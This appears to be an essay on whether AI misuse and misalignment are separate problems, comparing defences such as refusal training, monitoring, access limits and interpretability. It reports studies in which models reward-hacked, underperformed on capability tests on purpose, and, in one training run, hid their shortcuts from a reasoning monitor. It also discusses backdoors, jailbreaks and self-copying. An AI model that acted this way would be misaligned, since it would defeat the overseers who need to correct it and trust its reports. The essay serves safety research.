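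Human supervisors have the same weakness. CNAS describes a robotic arm that learned from the feedback of people watching it through a camera. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to them.

The FAR.AI essay subjectively rates the risk of alignment methods by the main model's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. Training against a reward model is rated high risk, because fooling that model directly raises the main model's score. Imitating human examples is rated low to medium risk, because the main model only has to match the examples. The essay puts the chance that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society at 20%, and the chance that they never will at 35%. It therefore favours looking for alignment methods that still work when the helpers have flaws.

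This is a good argument that alignment researchers need robustness, but they mainly need it in helper models, such as reward models. A company could protect its reward model well and still sell a chatbot that any patient user can jailbreak. The essay accepts this, arguing that an aligned main model would not necessarily be dangerous just because people could exploit it. An army that expects a capable opponent could hardly treat an exploitable model as safe.

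Another argument treats a successful jailbreak as misalignment by definition, because the developer intended the model to refuse and it didn't. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, observe that people would consider a model with no such weaknesses aligned, at least in this respect. But some jailbreaks deceive the model, much as a forged invoice can deceive a loyal employee into paying it. Under Google DeepMind's definition, a model is misaligned only if it in some sense knows that it is causing harm the developer did not intend. The spies who divided their attack into innocent-looking jobs kept Claude from knowing that it was causing harm. A jailbreak is closer to misalignment when the model writes out instructions that it recognises as dangerous.

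Misalignment can also weaken a defence against hostile people. Shah and colleagues say a developer can argue that criminals can't do severe harm with a model by showing either that attackers have failed to get past the safeguards or that the model lacks the necessary ability. The second argument fails if the model deliberately does badly on the ability tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses misuse and loss of control in separate chapters, but its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

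### Scores that rise and fall together

If hostile people and misaligned models were the same problem, models that resist attackers should also behave well when nobody is attacking them. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from resisting jailbreaks to accepting shutdown. Many of the scenarios put the model under pressure over several turns. In one, a user with a flawed business plan mentions having been through a start-up accelerator, and the model has to stand by its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the responses from 1 to 5, and its grades correlated closely with those of human raters on a sample of 50 scenarios (r = 0.84).

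Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, and about 95% of the correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive. Petrova and Burden then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first combination accounted for 60.2% of the variation, and the second for only 7.8%. They compare this general alignment factor to *g*, the general factor that psychologists find in intelligence tests, and suggest that training a model on one property may improve others.

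The correlations can't establish that, because something else may raise all the scores at once. For example, a company that spends heavily on safety might train its model to resist jailbreaks and separately train it to be honest. Its model would then score higher on both than the model of a rival that spends little, even if neither kind of training affects the other. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility. General ability might also raise all the scores. Among the 19 models with a score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, that score had a correlation of 0.72 with the alignment factor, so ability could account for about 52% of the variance in the factor (0.72 squared).

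A shared stage of training could have the same effect. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team attributes Gemini's safety properties largely to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. If one set of examples teaches a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to be honest, its scores for refusal and honesty will rise together. A developer could still change the examples for one without changing those for the other.

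The detailed scores are also evidence against treating alignment as a single quantity. Robustness to attack was the weakest of the six categories for 14 of the 24 models, including the three with the best overall scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4.88 on safety but 4.03 on robustness. The general factor accounted for about 93% of the differences between models on strategic deception but only about 1% on self-preservation. The sample of 24 is small for 37 behaviours, particularly since several of the models come from the same company. The 75 robustness scenarios are also a fixed set, so they provide little evidence about how a model would withstand an attacker who studies it and adapts.

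To find out whether one defence serves both purposes, researchers have to change either a model's alignment or its resistance to misuse and measure the effect on the other. Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking come closest to this. CNAS notes that the models that learned to cheat also became more willing to cooperate with malicious activities, so a fault that arose without an attacker made them more useful to attackers. To show the reverse, researchers would have to train a model only against jailbreaks and then check whether it deceives its overseers less.

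### Arguments for two problems

Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because they think the two need different defences. Against misuse, they want to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them. They first test whether the model has a dangerous ability, and add protections only if it does. Developers can then train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious use, admit only vetted users and guard the weights against theft. Removing the ability would be better, but nobody has found a reliable way to do that, and it might interfere with legitimate uses. Society can also prepare, for example by using AI to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before criminals exploit them.

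The plan against misalignment has two lines of defence. The first is to train the model to have the right goals. Developers use AI to help people judge work they couldn't check alone, train the model on those judgements, and look for the situations where it most needs them. For the second, developers assume this training has failed, so they treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can reach and monitoring what it does.

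Monitoring and access limits appear in both plans, which supports CNAS's view that many tools apply to both dangers. But each danger requires monitoring and limiting a different party. Checking customers' identities limits who can use a model, but not what the model can do with its tools. A filter that reads customers' prompts would not detect an agent deciding on its own to create fake accounts. A company can use the same logs and security staff against both dangers, but the staff have to look for different things in each case.

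Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go further and argue that solving one problem may make the other worse. Misaligned AGI, which they define as hypothetical AI that surpasses people in virtually all cognitive abilities, may take power from humanity. But it would be a poor tool for a would-be dictator, because it would not follow a long plan reliably. Aligned AGI will do what somebody wants, and that person may want to dominate everyone else.

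This is not true by definition, as they acknowledge, because it depends on whose goals the system follows. If developers aligned it with everyone's interests, there would be no outsiders for it to harm. But in practice, the same techniques that align a model with one group can realign it with another. Feedback training makes a model more helpful and honest, so a criminal who gets past its refusals receives better instructions. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity to make it more honest, and reversing the change makes it less honest. Even corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it, would let someone who steals the model change it to serve their own purposes.

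Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat robustness as an exception. It makes a model's behaviour more stable without giving anyone a new way to direct it, so it should reduce misuse without directly making anything else worse. But they add that a perfectly robust system would also resist redirection by its own developers, so if its original goals were bad, it would keep them.

They call their case speculative, and one weakness is that much of it compares an aligned model with one that nobody can control, which few customers would buy. Almost any improvement that makes a model more useful to honest people also makes it more useful to criminals. For a developer choosing between two products that both work, how well each one refuses harmful requests matters more than the comparison with an uncontrollable model. The argument is more worrying when the developer or its government wants to do harm,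 because they can remove the refusals.

They think social measures rarely involve this trade-off. Less competitive pressure between companies, outside risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and customer identity checks could reduce one danger without increasing the other, and some would reduce both. One exception they identify is publishing a powerful model's weights, which lets independent safety researchers study the model and spreads power more widely, but also makes the model available to anyone who wants to misuse it.

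In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control, argued that companies could manage catastrophic misuse without making their models much harder to jailbreak. Greenblatt's examples were biological weapons and cybercrime. Few ordinary customers need detailed help with laboratory biology, so a company could block the subject for most people and serve biologists separately after checking who they are. Large-scale cybercrime requires heavy use, so a company has many chances to notice it and close the account.

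These measures would do nothing about a model that misbehaves while working for an honest biologist, so they support the view that there are two problems. But they follow the same reasoning as AI control, in which the developer accepts that the model may fail and limits the damage a failure can do. Greenblatt's measures also depend on the company knowing its customers. The Chinese group lied about its identity, and a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home has no account for the company to close.

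### Six defences against three threats

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, because nobody has measured the main defences side by side against each threat. A tampered model is one that a supplier, insider or outsider has deliberately corrupted, and unprompted misalignment is misalignment that nobody caused on purpose.

| Defence | Hostile user | Tampered model | Unprompted misalignment |
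|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Useful, but jailbreaks get past it | Weak | Weak |
| Access limits | Strong if they restrict the user | Strong if they restrict the model | Strong if they restrict the model |
| Monitoring | Useful, especially across many requests | Useful once the bad behaviour starts | Useful while the model's actions or reasoning reveal it |
| Data provenance | Little use | Strong, if the records are complete | Partial |
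| Interpretability | Some use in detecting attacks | Promising | Promising |
| Staff vetting | Little use | Useful against insiders | No direct use |

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it suits defence against hostile users. Refusals and filters together can be very effective, since experts now need hours to break the best-protected models. But a tampered model may refuse every harmful request until its trigger appears, and backdoors have survived safety training. A misaligned model can do harm even when the request is harmless. UK AISI, for example, asked Mythos 5 to complete a permitted exercise, so the request contained nothing to refuse.

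The rating for access limits depends on whose access the developer limits. Admitting only vetted customers is one of the better protections against hostile users, and it reduces the number of people who could supply a backdoor's trigger. It does not restrain a model that misbehaves by itself, so the developer also has to limit the model's own access to the internet, passwords and other systems. CNAS is particularly worried about a model copying itself to outside computers, because its operators would then lose most of their ability to change it or shut it down. CNAS also expects users to press for looser limits as models improve, since an intelligence system is more valuable when it has more data.

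Monitoring works best against users who need many requests, because the pattern may be suspicious even when each request looks innocent. A monitor has nothing to find in a tampered model's behaviour until somebody uses the trigger, but it may then stop the damage. Monitors can read a misaligned model's actions and written reasoning, though the reasoning can mislead them, as Mythos 5's explanations probably would have.

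Data provenance means keeping records of where training material came from and who changed it. It does almost nothing to stop a customer from jailbreaking a finished product, but it is the only defence in the table that can show who was responsible for tampering. It gives partial protection against unprompted misalignment, because some ordinary text seems to teach models to misbehave. CNAS cites evidence that stories about rogue computers, such as HAL 9000 in the *Space Odyssey* series, and researchers' own discussions of misalignment contribute to the problem. A developer with good records could find and filter such text. But a model can also learn to cheat from the rewards it receives, and records of its training material would not reveal that.

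Developers can use interpretability to detect a hostile request, even an innocently worded one, if the model's internal activity resembles its activity on dangerous subjects. Inspectors may also be able to use it to find bad behaviour in tampered and misaligned models without knowing what would trigger it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* adds that such tools are hard for a model to fool, because the model has only indirect influence over its own weights. That advantage shrinks if developers repeatedly use a tool to choose which training runs to continue, since they will tend to keep runs whose problems the tool misses. A supplier who controls the whole training process can, in theory, hide a backdoor from any inspector.

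Staff vetting reduces the risk that an employee will poison the data or steal the weights. Shah and colleagues would also limit how many people can access the weights on their own, which helps when vetting misses someone. Neither measure stops a hostile customer without inside help, or prevents unprompted misalignment, because honest and careful employees can still train a model on rewards that lead it to cheat.

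The rows for refusal training and staff vetting fit the view that hostile people and misaligned models are separate problems, because both defences are aimed mainly at people and do little about misalignment that nobody planted. The rows for interpretability and limits on what a model can reach fit the view that they are one problem. In most rows, a model tampered with by a hostile person also needs similar treatment to a misaligned one. Whether the danger comes through the prompt or is already in the weights therefore often matters more for choosing defences than whether a person is to blame.

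### Where the comparison with human insiders fails

Developers who treat a model as an untrusted insider can draw on decades of security practice. Banks and intelligence agencies give employees only the access they need, keep records of what they do and require two people to approve important actions. All three measures can apply to an AI agent, but some security practices rely on facts about people that aren't true of models.

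An employer can check a job applicant's references, debts and criminal record, and can threaten an employee with dismissal or prison. A newly trained model has no past outside its training. The nearest equivalent to references is its record in tests, which it may have recognised as tests. It isn't clear that any threat would deter it, or that a developer should want a model that behaves well only when it might get caught.

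A bigger difference is that copies of a model share any misalignment. Suppose one employee in a hundred is dishonest. If two employees chosen independently must approve each payment, the chance that both are dishonest is one in ten thousand. Now suppose a model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being misaligned, and a company has one copy propose payments and another approve them. The chance that both copies are misaligned is still one in a hundred, so the approval adds much less protection than it appears to. This is a reason to have models from different developers check one another, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest.

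Recruitment also works differently. A spy recruiting an employee has to find someone suitable, approach them and risk being reported. An outsider can try to turn an AI agent by prompt injection thousands of times at little risk. The agent may obey an injected instruction on one task and behave perfectly on the next, so its record can look good even though anyone with the right text can redirect it.

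Other differences help the defender. An employer can't return an employee to the moment before a crime and see what happens if one detail changes, but UK AISI did roughly that with Mythos 5. Developers can also examine a model's internal activity, retrain it, or withdraw every copy they control at once. The insider comparison is most useful for deciding how much access to give a model, but it is a poor guide to how much to trust a model because of its good record.

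### When punishing bad reasoning hides it

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Overseers may catch misbehaviour by reading this reasoning, because a model that is about to cheat often writes that it will. Penalising a model for writing about cheating is also a reasonable defence, and it may reduce cheating, but it conflicts with this monitoring because the model may instead keep cheating and write about it less.

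Google found an example of the second outcome in one of its training runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the result does not describe Argon.

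During training, terms related to hacking (here, gaming the task) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Somebody who judged the model by its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

To see how this affects a monitor, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts during a period at the start of training, and that the number of shortcuts then grew at the same rate as the signs of them.

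| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would miss 112 at the start and 459 at the end, about four times as many. The number of shortcuts mentioned would fall by only about 10%, compared with a 61% fall in hacking-related terms. The two figures can differ because a shortcut that the model used to discuss at length and now mentions once still counts as mentioned.

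Training that penalises reasoning for mentioning a shortcut, but rewards solutions that score well, favours attempts that take the shortcut without mentioning it. The model could therefore have hidden its shortcuts without intending to. Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The comparison covers only small runs at one company, but it agrees with a 2025 warning by Shah and colleagues that using a monitor as a training signal could lead a model to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it.

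Worries about hostile users make the conflict harder to avoid. A model's reasoning may contain instructions that its answer withholds, so a developer who shows the reasoning to customers has a motive to train it to be harmless. A developer worried that the model is misaligned wants to leave the reasoning untrained, so that it remains useful as evidence. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary. This protects the evidence but also prevents outsiders from reading it, as UK AISI found when it tested GPT-5 for sabotage.

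Hostile users also learn how to evade a monitor from its decisions, as UK AISI's automated jailbreak did, but a company can cut off that feedback by closing a user's account. When a model is in training, the developer itself supplies the feedback, and can only avoid teaching the model to evade the monitor by keeping the monitor out of the training.

Buyers can create the same pressure without changing how models are trained. CNAS warns that if governments mark down models whose reasoning shows signs of misalignment, developers will have an incentive to remove those signs. A ministry looking for the safest model might then buy the one whose faults were best hidden.

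Leaving a model's reasoning alone may not keep it informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. Both are imperfect measures, but the researchers expect that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Cheng adds that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

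Training might also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model for reasoning that tells a reader what its output will be. The measure is mutual information, which in its simplest form is

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Y is the output, R is the reasoning, and H is the reader's uncertainty. A reader who thinks an honest solution and a shortcut are equally likely has one bit of uncertainty. The model gets the full reward if its reasoning always reveals which is coming, because that removes the whole bit, and no reward if the reasoning looks the same in both cases. The reward doesn't depend on whether the output is good or bad, so the model gains nothing by hiding a shortcut.

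The method made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning was intact. That would help against both hostile users and misaligned models, since an overseer could anticipate a harmful answer whoever was responsible for it. But the developer would still need another way to stop the shortcuts, and would have to keep that training from penalising the reasoning again.
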